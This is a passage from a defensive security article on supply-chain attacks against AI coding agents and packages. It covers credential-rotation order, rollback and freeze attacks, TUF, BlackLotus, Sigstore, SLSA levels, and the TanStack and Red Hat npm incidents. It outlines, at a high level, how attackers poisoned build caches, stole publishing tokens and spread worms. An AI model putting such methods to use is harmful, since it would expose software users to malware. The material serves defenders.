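| Publish token, cloud key, automation token | Publish token and cloud key |
| Cloud key, publish token, automation token | Publish token and cloud key |

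Only the two orders that begin with the automation token lock the intruder out. In each of the others, the intruder uses the old automation token to read at least one new secret.

Replacing secrets in random order is riskier when there are more of them. If a team replaces *n* secrets this way and one of them can read the rest, the chance of replacing that one first is 1/*n*, and on average (*n* − 1)/2 of the new secrets leak. With 30 secrets, the chance of replacing that one first is 1 in 30, and an average of 14.5 new secrets leak.

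Replacing the automation token first is still not quite enough. Teams often create a new credential before cancelling the old one, so that nothing stops working in between. If this team does that, the intruder can use the old automation token to read the new one, and then use the new one to read everything saved after it. Even if the team cancels the old automation token first, the old publish token works until the team cancels it too, which leaves the intruder time to upload a malicious release.

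Cancelling all three secrets before issuing any replacement solves both problems. The store then holds nothing new for the intruder to read, so the team can cancel the old secrets in any order. It should still start with the most dangerous ones, because the work takes a few minutes and each secret remains usable until it is cancelled.

This method assumes that cancelled credentials stop working and that the team's list of credentials is complete. Both assumptions have failed in practice. Cline believed it had cancelled a token that was still active, and the Trivy team left at least one compromised identity off its list. An intruder can also use a powerful credential to create another that was never in the store, as the attacker on agent-framework probably did by adding a maintainer account to the project on PyPI. Replacing credentials in any order won't remove one that the team doesn't know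 exists, so the list has to include accounts, tokens and keys created since the break-in.

### A safer order for recovery

These failures suggest the following order for recovering from an attack on a project's releases:

1. **Isolate.** Stop the build and release jobs, disconnect affected machines and keep a copy of the logs. This prevents further releases through the pipeline while the team works out what the intruder could reach.
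2. **Cancel.** Revoke every credential within the intruder's reach, including those with no sign of misuse, and remove any accounts the intruder may have added.
3. **Test the cancellation.** Try to use each old credential from a safe machine and confirm that the service refuses it. The team needs to keep a protected copy of each secret, or at least its fingerprint, until this is done.
4. **Rebuild from a clean system.** Set up new build machines from trusted copies, with empty caches, and don't try to clean the old ones.
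5. **Issue new secrets.** Create them only for the rebuilt system, with no more access than each job needs.
6. **Release.** Publish the repaired version once the team has compared earlier releases with their source code.

Some of these steps can overlap, such as when one group rebuilds the machines while another cancels credentials. But new secrets have to come after the second, third and fourth steps, because leftover malware or an old credential that still works could expose them too.

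The best-known official guidance, a 2012 incident-handling guide from the US standards institute NIST, has a similar sequence. It moves from containment to eradication and then to recovery. Its examples of eradication include disabling breached accounts, and its examples of recovery include rebuilding systems and changing passwords, so it also separates cancelling old access from creating new access. The order above adds a test for each cancelled credential and requires systems to be rebuilt before new secrets are created, whereas the 2012 guide gives no order for those two steps. NIST replaced the guide with a more general document in 2025.

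Software makers were less careful about the order of steps in their instructions to affected users. LiteLLM's list of immediate actions puts rotating all secrets first, before looking for the malicious startup file. According to Trend Micro, the stealer also installed a background service that checked for new instructions about every 50 minutes. If a user created new keys on the same machine before removing that service, the attacker could steal those too. A leftover hook in an agent's settings causes the same problem. Aqua's advice to Trivy users likewise puts rotation three steps before the search for files that the malware may have left on developers' machines.

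Attackers may use stolen keys within hours, which is a good argument for rotating keys first. But rotation involves two actions with different deadlines. Users should cancel the old keys immediately, from a different machine if possible, and create the new ones after rebuilding the affected machine.

### What does it cost to stop?

Replacing secrets gradually lets a service keep running, while cancelling them all at once breaks everything that depends on them. Cancelling a project's publishing credentials is usually less disruptive, because copies of the software that people have already installed don't need a publish token to run. The project can't release anything for a while, which mainly harms users who are waiting for an urgent security fix. LiteLLM went six days between the attack and its next version.

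Stopping a security tool also leaves the projects that depend on it either unscanned or unable to build. The Trivy maintainers restarted gradually, beginning with releases of the scanner's vulnerability data. This was sensible because a scanner with old data misses newly discovered flaws even if the program itself is sound.

Much of the disruption affected people who had no part in the mistake. When the maintainers deleted the tampered Trivy tags, builds that used them failed. GitHub then permanently blocked reuse of the deleted trivy-action tag names, so the maintainers had to publish the old versions under slightly different names, and users had to edit their build scripts. Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that only a small number of the foundation's projects used Trivy's add-on, but as a precaution the foundation switched off all the outside add-ons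 that it had allowed because GitHub had verified their creators. It told its projects to expect build failures and to request approval for the add-ons they needed.

That was arguably excessive for an attack on one company's tools, but on 20 March nobody knew which other projects had lost credentials to the scanner. The attack on KICS three days later came through this kind of add-on. A failed build is also easier to notice and repair than a stolen key.

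The decision is harder when customers need the credentials to keep a service working. The Guardrails AI advisory, GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), announced that all keys for two of the company's hosted services would stop working at 2 p.m. Pacific time on 13 May, 44 hours after the malicious upload, and asked customers to replace theirs before then. The notice helped customers avoid an interruption, but stolen keys also kept working until the deadline unless their owners replaced them sooner.

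The delay was defensible because the maintainers had found no evidence that user data had left through their systems. A delay would be much harder to justify for credentials that can read other secrets or publish software. A company that can't cancel every credential at once could cancel those first and give customers a short deadline for the rest.

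## How can a patched agent be pushed back to its vulnerable version?

After the maker publishes a repaired release, copies of the flawed one remain on download servers, in caches and on users' disks. The maker's signature on those copies stays valid because it covers the file's bytes, which haven't changed. In a rollback attack, someone gets a system to accept one of these older, genuine releases and then exploits the flaw the maker has already fixed. The attacker can do this without a signing key and without altering the program.

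A freeze attack keeps a program on its old version. The attacker, who might control the network or a download mirror, keeps answering the program's update checks with an old, correctly signed reply that lists the installed version as the latest. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, count an attack as successful if the computer ends up with anything but the newest version, even if the installed software is genuine. None of the update systems they examined used signed files to show that a reply was recent. Most relied on an encrypted connection or had no protection. An encrypted connection doesn't help if the attacker controls the server.

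### How The Update Framework works

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to resist these attacks even when attackers have stolen some of a project's keys. A project that uses TUF publishes four small signed files alongside its software, each belonging to a role with its own keys. The table follows the 2010 design, but later versions call the release role "snapshot".

| Role | What its signed file contains | How long the file is valid | What a thief can do with this role alone |
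|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many must sign | Up to several years | Anything, by naming their own keys for the other roles |
| Targets | The length and hash of each available software file | Roughly until the next expected release | Nothing immediately |
| Release | The hashes of the current root and targets files | A little longer than the usual gap between changes to the targets file | Nothing immediately |
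| Timestamp | The hash of the current release file | A day or two | Hide updates until one of the other files expires |

An agent program that used TUF would look for an update as follows:

1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the file is no older than the last one it saw.
2. If the timestamp file lists a new release file, it downloads that file, compares the hash and makes the same checks.
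3. If the release file lists a new root file, it downloads and checks that file, then starts again with the keys it names. If there is a new targets file, it downloads and checks that too.
4. It finds the new version in the targets file, downloads it, and passes it to the installer only if the length and hash match.

An attacker who replays last month's files fails at the first step, because the timestamp file has expired. Combining a fresh timestamp file with an old targets file fails too, because the hashes don't match.

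The check against older files requires a record of the files already received. A laptop that received file number 40 yesterday will reject number 39 today, but a newly built container may have no such record, so it depends more on the expiry dates. Someone who can set its clock back can make expired files look valid.

An attacker with the right keys can also misuse the check. In a fast-forward attack, described in the documentation of The Update Framework (TUF), the attacker raises the version numbers far above their real values, so clients reject genuine updates as rollbacks. Programming errors are another risk. Cybersecurity Help lists a flaw in TUF's own Go implementation, which didn't correctly check for rollbacks in files other than the root file.

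Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the constant re-signing by far the most controversial part of the design, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. A project that fails to renew its timestamp file also can't deliver updates. Re-signing still seems worthwhile for an agent that updates itself, because a freeze attack would otherwise withhold security fixes without any visible failure.

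### One stolen key, then two

Suppose three maintainers each hold a key for the targets role, and clients require two signatures. A thief copies one key and signs a list that includes a malicious release. Clients find only one valid signature and reject the list. The maintainers then use the root keys to publish a new root file that replaces the stolen key. The thief now has no valid keys and would have to steal two more to sign a list that clients accept.

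If the thief steals two of the keys before the maintainers notice, the false list has enough signatures. But clients accept it only if its hash is in the release file and that file's hash is in the timestamp file, so the thief must also control the release and timestamp roles. Samuel and colleagues therefore see no immediate threat from the loss of the targets keys alone. However, projects may automate those two roles on one server, and an intruder who controls that server and has two targets keys can send malicious updates.

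Two stolen keys do more damage if they belong to the root role, because the thief can then publish a root file that names new keys for every role. The maintainers can sign a competing file, but clients can't tell which one is genuine, so the maintainers have to reach users through some other trusted channel.

If each key has a 10% chance of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two of three are stolen is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If any one key were enough to sign, the relevant risk would be the chance that at least one is stolen, which is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The benefit disappears if the maintainers keep all three keys on one machine, where a single credential stealer could take them all.

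### BlackLotus: Microsoft had patched the flaw but not revoked the files

Secure Boot is a firmware feature that controls which programs can run before the operating system starts. The firmware runs a program if the program's hash or its signer's certificate is on an allowed list and neither is on a forbidden list.

In January 2022, Microsoft fixed CVE-2022-21894, a flaw in Windows startup programs that allowed an attacker to bypass Secure Boot, but it didn't add the flawed programs to the forbidden list. A public demonstration of the attack appeared in August, and by October someone was selling malware called BlackLotus for $5,000. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), the first public analysis of the malware, found that it used this flaw and worked on fully updated Windows 11 computers.

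BlackLotus's installer, which needs administrator rights, copies old startup programs signed by Microsoft onto the computer. Some installers contain these programs, while others download them from Microsoft's server for debugging files. The installer then restarts the computer. The programs' signatures are valid, so the firmware runs them, and the malware exploits the flaw in them. During that startup, BlackLotus registers the attacker's key as trusted, so it doesn't need the flaw in later startups. It can then disable Windows Defender and other protections.

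Microsoft began offering revocations in May 2023. According to *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), a guide the company keeps updating, Microsoft first listed vulnerable startup programs individually. In April 2024, it switched to revoking the 2011 certificate used to sign all the older ones. Windows updates have included a version of this revocation for general deployment since July 2024, but it is off by default. Microsoft has promised at least six months' notice before making it compulsory. In June 2026, more than four years after the original patch, the guide still gave no date for that.

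Revoking the certificate also disables existing rescue disks and installation drives that depend on it. The revocation can't be undone while Secure Boot remains in use, even by reformatting the disk. Some firmware can't update its lists correctly, and the guide describes problems with certain HP computers, machines with Qualcomm firmware and VMware virtual machines. A hasty rollout could leave many computers unable to start.

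Firmware also has little room for the forbidden list. In a July 2026 analysis, ESET cites a typical limit of 32 kilobytes. The response to one earlier flaw, BootHole, took up 10 kilobytes with 150 hashes and three certificates.

In Microsoft's newer method, the startup program instead compares its security version number with a single minimum stored in the firmware, and stops if its number is too low. Microsoft raises both numbers when it fixes a serious flaw, which stops all earlier programs that perform the check. Programs from before 2024 don't perform it, so administrators still have to revoke the old certificate.

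ESET found a similar gap in 11 old "shims", small programs signed by Microsoft that start Linux and other software. They were built before the version-based check for shims existed, so they ignore it. An attacker can copy one onto a computer that never used the software the shim came with, as long as the firmware trusts Microsoft's certificate for third-party software. Microsoft revoked the 11 shims on 9 June 2026, 113 days after ESET reported them.

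The expiry of the old certificates doesn't solve the problem because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates, as ESET points out. Programs signed with an expired certificate still run until someone revokes the certificate. The certificate for outside software expired on 27 June 2026. The one for Windows' own startup programs was due to expire on 19 October, according to Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing*.

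Switching to the replacement certificate isn't enough either. Intrinsec's *BitLocker bypass* describes an attack that opens an encrypted disk in a few minutes, given physical access to the computer. The attack uses a startup program from before a July 2025 fix. It works whether that program was signed with the 2011 or the 2023 certificate, because Secure Boot checks the certificate and not the version. Intrinsec recommends requiring a PIN at startup. The minimum version number adds further protection but is still far from widely used.

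### How old agents return, and who enforces a minimum

An old version of an agent can return without an attack on the firmware. Vaughan (2026), in *Your Codex CLI Version Is a Security Boundary*, warns that old versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can persist on laptops, in build and container images, and in long-running sessions. Checking the installed version isn't enough, because a background session keeps running the version it started with. A container image stores a complete software environment, including the agent, so a container started from an old image runs the old version.

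Lock files, which record the exact versions and hashes of a project's packages, have the same weakness. If someone restores an old lock file, the installer fetches the old packages and all the hashes match. A build cache can also supply an old package after the registry has removed it.

npm and PyPI don't enforce a minimum version for the packages they host. When a maintainer marks an npm release as deprecated, people who install it see a warning but still receive it. Even the tampered Cline 2.3.0 remained available after it was flagged, according to Plate, in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*. PyPI lets maintainers "yank" a release, and installers then skip it unless a project asks for that exact version.

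Old settings can be dangerous too. A project may still contain the line that let older versions of Claude Code skip permission prompts, and that line takes effect again if someone opens the project with one of those versions. Restoring settings from a backup can bring back a malicious hook that the user deleted, even if the agent program is up to date.

Claude Code has let companies enforce a minimum version since 4 June 2026, according to VibecodedThis' *Claude Code 2.1.163 Lets Enterprises Lock Users to Approved Versions*. Administrators can also set a maximum. Anthropic writes in its release notes that a version outside this range won't start and directs the user to an approved one.

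The minimum version setting has several gaps. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, it doesn't end sessions that are already running. Versions from before June presumably ignore it, much as the old shims ignore newer checks. Claude Code normally takes most managed settings from a single source, so a minimum set in a file on the machine may have no effect if the company's online console supplies other settings.

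A separate setting prevents Claude Code's automatic updater from installing anything older than a chosen version. According to *claude settings*, a community guide, Claude Code sets this limit itself when a user switches to the "stable" channel. Otherwise, switching to that slower channel could cause an accidental rollback.

For Codex, Vaughan recommends a check in the build pipeline that stops the job if the version is too old. He also says OpenAI's file of enforced requirements can set a minimum version. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes that file as covering approvals, the sandbox, web search, hooks and MCP servers. The description doesn't mention versions, so a company should test such a minimum before relying on it.

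A check inside the agent program can't stop someone who replaces the program with a copy that lacks the check. For stronger protection, a company can have the operating system run only executables with approved hashes. The model's provider could also refuse requests from old versions, although a modified program could report a false version number.

### Returning to an older version safely

Operators sometimes need to go back to an older release because the newest one is malicious. After the attack on agent-framework, Microsoft advised users to pin version 1.26.0, which was older than both malicious releases. A rule against ever installing a lower version would have blocked that downgrade.

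Suppose version 1.0 of an agent has a serious flaw, 1.1 fixes it, 1.2 adds a feature, and an attacker publishes 1.3. The operator wants to return to 1.2 without letting an attacker restore 1.0. The table compares four rules, assuming the attacker can't change them.

| Rule | Can an attacker restore 1.0? | Can the operator return to 1.2? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never install a lower version | No | No | Users have to wait for a clean 1.4 |
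| Block 1.0 and 1.3 by hash | No | Yes | The list grows and has to reach every machine |
| Set a security minimum of 1.1 | No | Yes | The minimum doesn't block 1.3 |
| Accept only what the maker's latest signed list offers | No | Yes, if the maker lists 1.2 again | Users depend on the maker to issue a new list |

TUF can let maintainers return to an older release while still blocking an attacker's rollback, because it checks the numbers of the signed files, not the version of the software. For example, the maintainers can publish targets file number 41, which offers version 1.2 again, and clients will still reject an attacker's copy of file number 38.

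The best choice for agents is probably to combine a security minimum with a short list of blocked releases. The maker would raise the minimum only for serious fixes, as Microsoft does with its startup programs, so operators could still move between the safe versions above it. A separate key should control the minimum, because an attacker who can publish a release could otherwise raise it above every clean version.

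An administrator could set Claude Code's maximum version to 1.2, but this wouldn't reliably block a malicious release with a higher version number. The program itself checks the limit, and an attacker who builds a malicious release can remove that check. The setting is more useful for holding back genuine releases that a company hasn't tested yet.

### Is it safer to delay updates?

Delaying the installation of new releases, as Claude Code's stable channel does, helps only if someone discovers a malicious release during the delay. The attacks on Amazon Q, Cline, LiteLLM and Microsoft's Python packages give a rough idea of how long a user would have had to wait.

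| Malicious release | Time until its removal or replacement | Would a one-day delay have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | Yes |
| durabletask, three versions | Less than two hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 40 minutes to three hours, depending on the account | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About eight hours | Yes |
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Roughly six to eight days | No |

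A one-day delay would have avoided all of these attacks except Amazon Q, for which even a week might not have been enough. The list probably makes delays look more effective than they are, because it contains only attacks that someone discovered. LiteLLM's stealer, for example, was discovered because of a bug in its own code.

Even if everyone waits, some attacks will still be discovered, because security companies such as SafeDep scan new packages without waiting for a victim.

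Waiting before installing new releases doesn't help when an attacker moves an old version tag to malicious code, as in the Trivy attack, because the version still looks old. Pinning to a hash protects against this.

Waiting to update also delays fixes. Vaughan counts 12 fixes to Codex in seven weeks. If they came at regular intervals, a user who waited seven days before each update would be missing an average of 1.7 fixes at any time, compared with about 0.24 for a one-day delay. How much this matters depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw. The public demonstration that preceded BlackLotus came seven months after Microsoft's patch, so a week's delay would have made little difference. A week would matter much more for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

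A reasonable policy is to delay routine releases by at least a day and install urgent security fixes immediately. Release notes alone shouldn't qualify a release as urgent, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix. An advisory in the project's repository isn't fully independent either, because an intruder with a maintainer's account might be able to write one. Before skipping the delay, an operator should look for confirmation from the registry or an outside security company that the flaw is real and the release fixes it.

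## What do a signature and a provenance record prove?

An operator needs evidence that a release came from its real maker before installing it. A valid signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key, but not how the file was made. If malware on a maintainer's laptop alters a program just before the maintainer signs it, the altered program will still have a valid signature.

A provenance record covers more of the file's history than a signature does. The build system signs a statement that lists the file's hash, the source repository and commit, and the build instructions. Users can compare these details with what they expected. A missing record is a warning sign only if the maker normally publishes one. Microsoft's genuine agent-framework 1.26.0, for example, had none.

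Verifying a signature or a provenance record doesn't assess the code itself. If a project's source code is malicious, the build system compiles it as usual and accurately records where it came from.

### How Sigstore signs a file without a permanent key

Makers who sign software in the traditional way keep a private key for years, and a thief who copies it can sign anything in their name. Sigstore, the free public signing service behind npm's provenance records, uses keys that exist for only a few minutes. A build job on GitHub signs a release as follows:

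1. The job asks GitHub for a short-lived login token. This is a statement, signed by GitHub, that identifies the repository, the branch and the workflow (the file of build instructions).
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the identity in the token. The certificate expires after ten minutes.
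4. The job signs the provenance record with the private key and then discards the key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to a public log called Rekor, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone quietly change or remove old ones.

A user can still verify the record's signature a year later, after the certificate has expired, because a trusted timestamp shows that the job signed the record while the certificate was valid. The user's software also confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the log contains the entry and that the file's hash matches the record.

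Users still have to decide which identity to expect. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate for their own repository, so a check that accepts every valid Sigstore signature would also accept a stranger's.

Maintainers can watch the public log for signatures they didn't make, which helps them discover misuse of the project's name but doesn't prevent it. Sigstore makes the login token more valuable to a thief, since anyone who obtains a job's token before it expires can get a certificate in the project's name.

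### Publishing without a stored token

After its npm token leaked, Cline adopted trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts the same kind of login token instead of a stored publish token. npm also automatically creates a provenance record for each release published this way, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

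Some other ecosystems have yet to adopt trusted publishing. The package manager for Apple's Swift language supports only long-lived credentials, and Gabe Braden proposes adding trusted publishing to it in *Trusted Publishing in SwiftPM* (2026).

Even on npm, maintainers until recently had a reason to keep an old-style token. Trusted publishing let them upload a version but not move labels such as "latest", so they needed a stored token to change the label after a release or rollback. Someone who stole that token could have pointed "latest" at an old, vulnerable version. On 30 September, GitHub announced in *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) that trusted publishing could now manage labels too. The permission is off by default, and existing tokens still work, so the change protects only projects that switch it on and delete the token.

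### The SLSA build levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for judging how far users can rely on a provenance record. The table summarises the levels in *Build*, the part of SLSA that covers build systems.

| Level | What the project and its build system must do | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provide a provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
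| 2 | Build on a hosted platform that creates and signs the record | Changes to the file after the build |
| 3 | Use a platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from build steps | Changes during the build |

A build step is any command in the project's instructions, such as one that installs packages or runs tests. At level 2, code in those steps may be able to reach the credentials used to sign the record, so a malicious test could obtain a valid signature for a tampered file. A level 3 platform keeps those credentials in a separate part of the system that build steps can't reach. It also has to stop one build from leaving behind anything that could alter another, even within the same project.

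According to SLSA's description of level 2, forging a provenance record takes a deliberate attack but "may be easy to perform", and the level mainly deters unsophisticated attackers and people who risk losing their job or legal standing.

The provenance record identifies the build system but not the level that system meets, so users have to find that out for themselves. This caused some confusion after the attack on TanStack.

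### TanStack: 84 malicious versions with valid records

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, two per package. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that npm accepted them through TanStack's genuine trusted-publishing configuration. The timeline comes from TanStack's *Postmortem*, written the same day by Tanner Linsley, who helped lead the response.

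| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker makes a copy (a fork) of TanStack's router repository and renames it, so that searches for forks will miss it |
| 11 May, about 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code to it, and an automated test runs the code |
| 11:29 | The test job saves tampered packages in the project's build cache |
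| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix, which starts a release job |
| 19:20:39 | Malicious code in the release job publishes the first set of versions |
| 19:20:47 | The job ends in failure |
| 19:26:14 | A second release job publishes the second set |
| 19:26:20 | That job also ends in failure |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

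The attack began with a pull request that nobody accepted. GitHub normally holds back automated tests on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and TanStack's main tests were never approved. However, a job that measured the size of the finished code used a trigger called pull_request_target, which doesn't wait for approval. This trigger is suitable for tasks such as labelling pull requests, but it is dangerous when the job also downloads and runs the proposed code, because that code gets the job's access to the main project. GitHub (2026) calls it one of the most commonly misused triggers on its build service.

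TanStack's developers had foreseen part of the danger, so they split the job in two and gave the part that ran outsiders' code read-only permissions. But GitHub's build service saves the cache with an internal credential that those permissions don't restrict, so the attacker could still poison the cache, much as Khan had described for Cline.

Almost eight hours later, the release job restored those packages and ran them. The job had permission to request login tokens, which it needed for trusted publishing. The malicious code read the token from the memory of the program that runs GitHub's jobs and used it to upload packages directly to npm. TanStack's own publishing step didn't run in either job because the tests before it had failed.

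The attacker didn't have to steal an npm token or change the release instructions. They also needed little original work, because they had copied the script for reading the token, including a comment crediting its source, from an attack in March 2025.

Anyone who installed one of the versions ran a credential stealer. The packages listed an extra dependency at an address that appeared to belong to TanStack's repository, but the code was in an attacker's fork. GitHub makes commits from every fork available through the original repository's address, so the address was weak evidence that TanStack had approved the code. The stealer also looked for other packages the victim could publish and infected them. According to SLSA's analysis, the worm, called Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

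TanStack couldn't delete most of the malicious versions itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. TanStack marked them as deprecated and asked npm's security team to take them down, which left them available for longer.

### Why the expected builder was no help

Suppose a company accepts a TanStack package only if GitHub's hosted build service made it from the main branch of TanStack's router repository, using the official release workflow. This rule is stricter than most users apply, but all 84 malicious versions would have satisfied it because the release job did run on that service, from that branch, with that workflow. Reading the source code at the recorded commit wouldn't have revealed the attacker's code, which was in the cache.

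Both jobs failed, yet 84 new versions appeared. This was more revealing, because a project shouldn't normally publish anything from a job that fails its tests. SLSA points out that the usual tools for checking provenance records ignore whether a job succeeded, and that an alert for versions published from failed jobs would have detected the attack within minutes.

This signal could probably have done no more than trigger an alert. According to TanStack's times, the two uploads came eight and six seconds before the jobs ended, so npm couldn't have used the jobs' failure as a reason to refuse them. A monitoring tool could still have sent an alert before 19:21, about half an hour ahead of the researcher's report. npm could also hold each new version until the job finishes and reject it if the job fails.

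Such a check would work only against a careless attacker. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malicious code broke the tests. If the tests had passed, the job would have ended normally, and TanStack thinks the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. Notifying maintainers of every new version, which TanStack did not do, would be more robust because they would recognize a release they hadn't planned. TanStack also notes that trusted publishing doesn't require anyone to review each upload, so any code in the release job can obtain permission to publish.

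### Did provenance fail?

Several reports on the attack said the malicious packages had valid SLSA level 3 records. If that were right, the highest build level would have given users no protection against a fairly ordinary attack.

The SLSA project responds that the signatures were valid but the build level was too low. npm's built-in provenance records meet level 2, which requires a hosted build and a signed record but no isolation. Level 3 requires the platform to prevent a build from putting false entries in a cache that another build uses, and from reaching the secrets that sign the record. The attacker did both, so a level 3 platform would have blocked this route.

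SLSA is right about the classification, and the requirements existed before the attack. But its defence is partly true by definition, because any platform with this weakness does not qualify for level 3. The defence does little to help users who saw a valid record and reasonably assumed the package was safe.

SLSA also claims that moving from level 2 to level 3 "directly addresses the class of attack used here". This is true of cache poisoning and theft of signing credentials, but too broad if the class includes malicious code running inside a genuine build. SLSA acknowledges in the same analysis that once an attacker's code runs in a trusted workflow, no rule about the resulting record can repair the damage.

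Malicious code can also get into a build through a dependency, without a poisoned cache. According to SLSA's *Frequently asked questions*, a build level covers one build and sets no requirements for the packages that go into it. SLSA chose this limit so that projects could improve without waiting for everyone they depend on. But if TanStack had used a level 3 platform and one of its ordinary dependencies had been malicious, the platform could have built the tampered package in isolation and issued an accurate level 3 record for it.

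SLSA also does not cover misuse of pull_request_target. Even with isolated builds, an outsider who can run code with a project's privileges may find other credentials to steal.

The protection level 3 offers also depends on what users check. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* says the build levels reduce these threats when the recipient compares the software with what they expected. An attacker who gains permission to publish might be unable to sign a level 3 record but could still upload a package without one. Users who require the record would reject that package, but others could still install it.

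GitHub has since closed the route used against TanStack. On 18 June, it released a version of its standard download step that refuses common ways of fetching an outsider's code under the dangerous trigger. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) followed on 26 June. Jobs that outsiders can start can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it, which should also stop the attack on Cline that Khan described.

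Scheduled jobs, and jobs that start when someone with write access pushes code, can still save to the shared cache. An intruder who gets malicious code into one of those jobs could influence a later build, so this change alone doesn't provide the isolation that level 3 requires. Projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by building with a shared workflow instead of one they write themselves. As SLSA notes, users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow.

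### Red Hat: a record that named the wrong branch

Three weeks after the TanStack attack, a worm got into more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages, and the infected releases also had valid provenance records. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that on 1 June 2026 someone used a compromised maintainer account to create temporary branches in the source repository, each containing a counterfeit release workflow. npm's trusted publishing checked the workflow's filename but accepted it from any branch, so the attacker did not need to change the protected main branch.

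Unlike the TanStack records, these contained a visible warning. They accurately identified the throwaway branch, but nobody had checked it (Proulx, 2026). A rule requiring releases to come from the main branch would have rejected every one of these packages. A level 3 platform without such a rule probably wouldn't have helped, because the attacker used the account's real access to start an ordinary build rather than breaking into one.

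In *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, Mascellino (2026) reports that CloudSEK linked another campaign in September to a compromised npm package with a valid provenance record from trusted publishing.

### The npm Trusted Publishing flaw

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker get a valid provenance record without breaking into the project. Bloom researcher Golan Myers found that npm initially identified a trusted repository by its owner and name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub assigns to each repository, so a different repository with the same owner and name could pass the check.

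Suppose Alice configures trusted publishing for her repository "alice/search-tool" and then renames her account without ever publishing from that repository. Someone else could register the name "alice", create a repository called "search-tool" and add a workflow with the expected filename. npm would then let them publish new versions of Alice's package.

Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and that the resulting release had a valid provenance record. GitHub already reserves an abandoned repository name if people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner's account disappeared or was renamed. Bloom says it counted only packages whose repository names an attacker could claim, and found more than 1,500.

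Together, the packages had a little over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most weren't widely used. They were exposed only if nobody had yet published from the named repository. The Hacker News makes this condition clear, but Zorz's description could suggest that every renamed repository was at risk. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether attackers had exploited the flaw.

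Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but didn't announce a fix until 2 October. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six more messages. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub hasn't said whether it applied this protection to configurations that had already been used to publish. Myers's description suggests that npm had already tied those configurations to the permanent identity, but GitHub hasn't confirmed this.

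npm also now rejects login tokens from jobs that start when someone comments on an issue, as it already did for jobs using pull_request_target. This wouldn't have stopped the TanStack attack, because the stolen token came from a genuine release job.

The table compares the details that a user could have checked in each case.

| Detail | TanStack | Red Hat | Bloom's demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
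| Repository name | As expected | As expected | As expected |
| Repository's permanent number | As expected | As expected | Different |
| Workflow filename | As expected | As expected | As expected |
| Branch | As expected | A temporary branch | Whatever the attacker chose |

A user who checked only the repository name and workflow filename would have accepted all three. Also checking the branch and the permanent number would have exposed the Red Hat packages and Bloom's demonstration, with little extra effort once a tool does the comparison.

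### Malicious changes that pass review

A provenance record links a package to its source code but doesn't show that anyone examined that code. If an attacker persuades a project's maintainers to accept a malicious change, or a maintainer adds one deliberately, the build system will still produce an accurate record of the malicious release.

Version 1.2 of SLSA added separate levels for source code, which require the service hosting the code to keep evidence of how each change was made, such as who made it and whether the project's rules required a review. This might have helped with the Amazon Q attack, in which an intruder used an overly powerful token to commit code directly. If Amazon had published such evidence and it had shown no review, a company that accepted only reviewed changes could have rejected the release.

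An insider with enough authority can get around the rules. SLSA gives the example of an administrator who switches off a branch's protection, adds a change and switches the protection back on. The hosting service's evidence is of little use unless the service prevents or records such actions. SLSA also acknowledges that a malicious change can satisfy every rule. In that case, the evidence shows that someone reviewed the code, but not that the reviewer understood it.

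### How many projects sign, and how many users check?

Some time after March 2026, Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined the 27 most-downloaded npm packages and found that about half didn't use trusted publishing. The sample is small and includes only the most popular packages, so it can't be used to estimate the rate across npm.

Commit may also have overestimated how many projects have given up stored tokens. It dates trusted publishing to 2023, but npm introduced provenance records that year and made trusted publishing generally available only in July 2025. Commit detects trusted publishing by looking for a provenance record, but a project can produce one while still publishing with a stored token. Some of the packages it counted as using trusted publishing may therefore still have a token that an attacker could steal.

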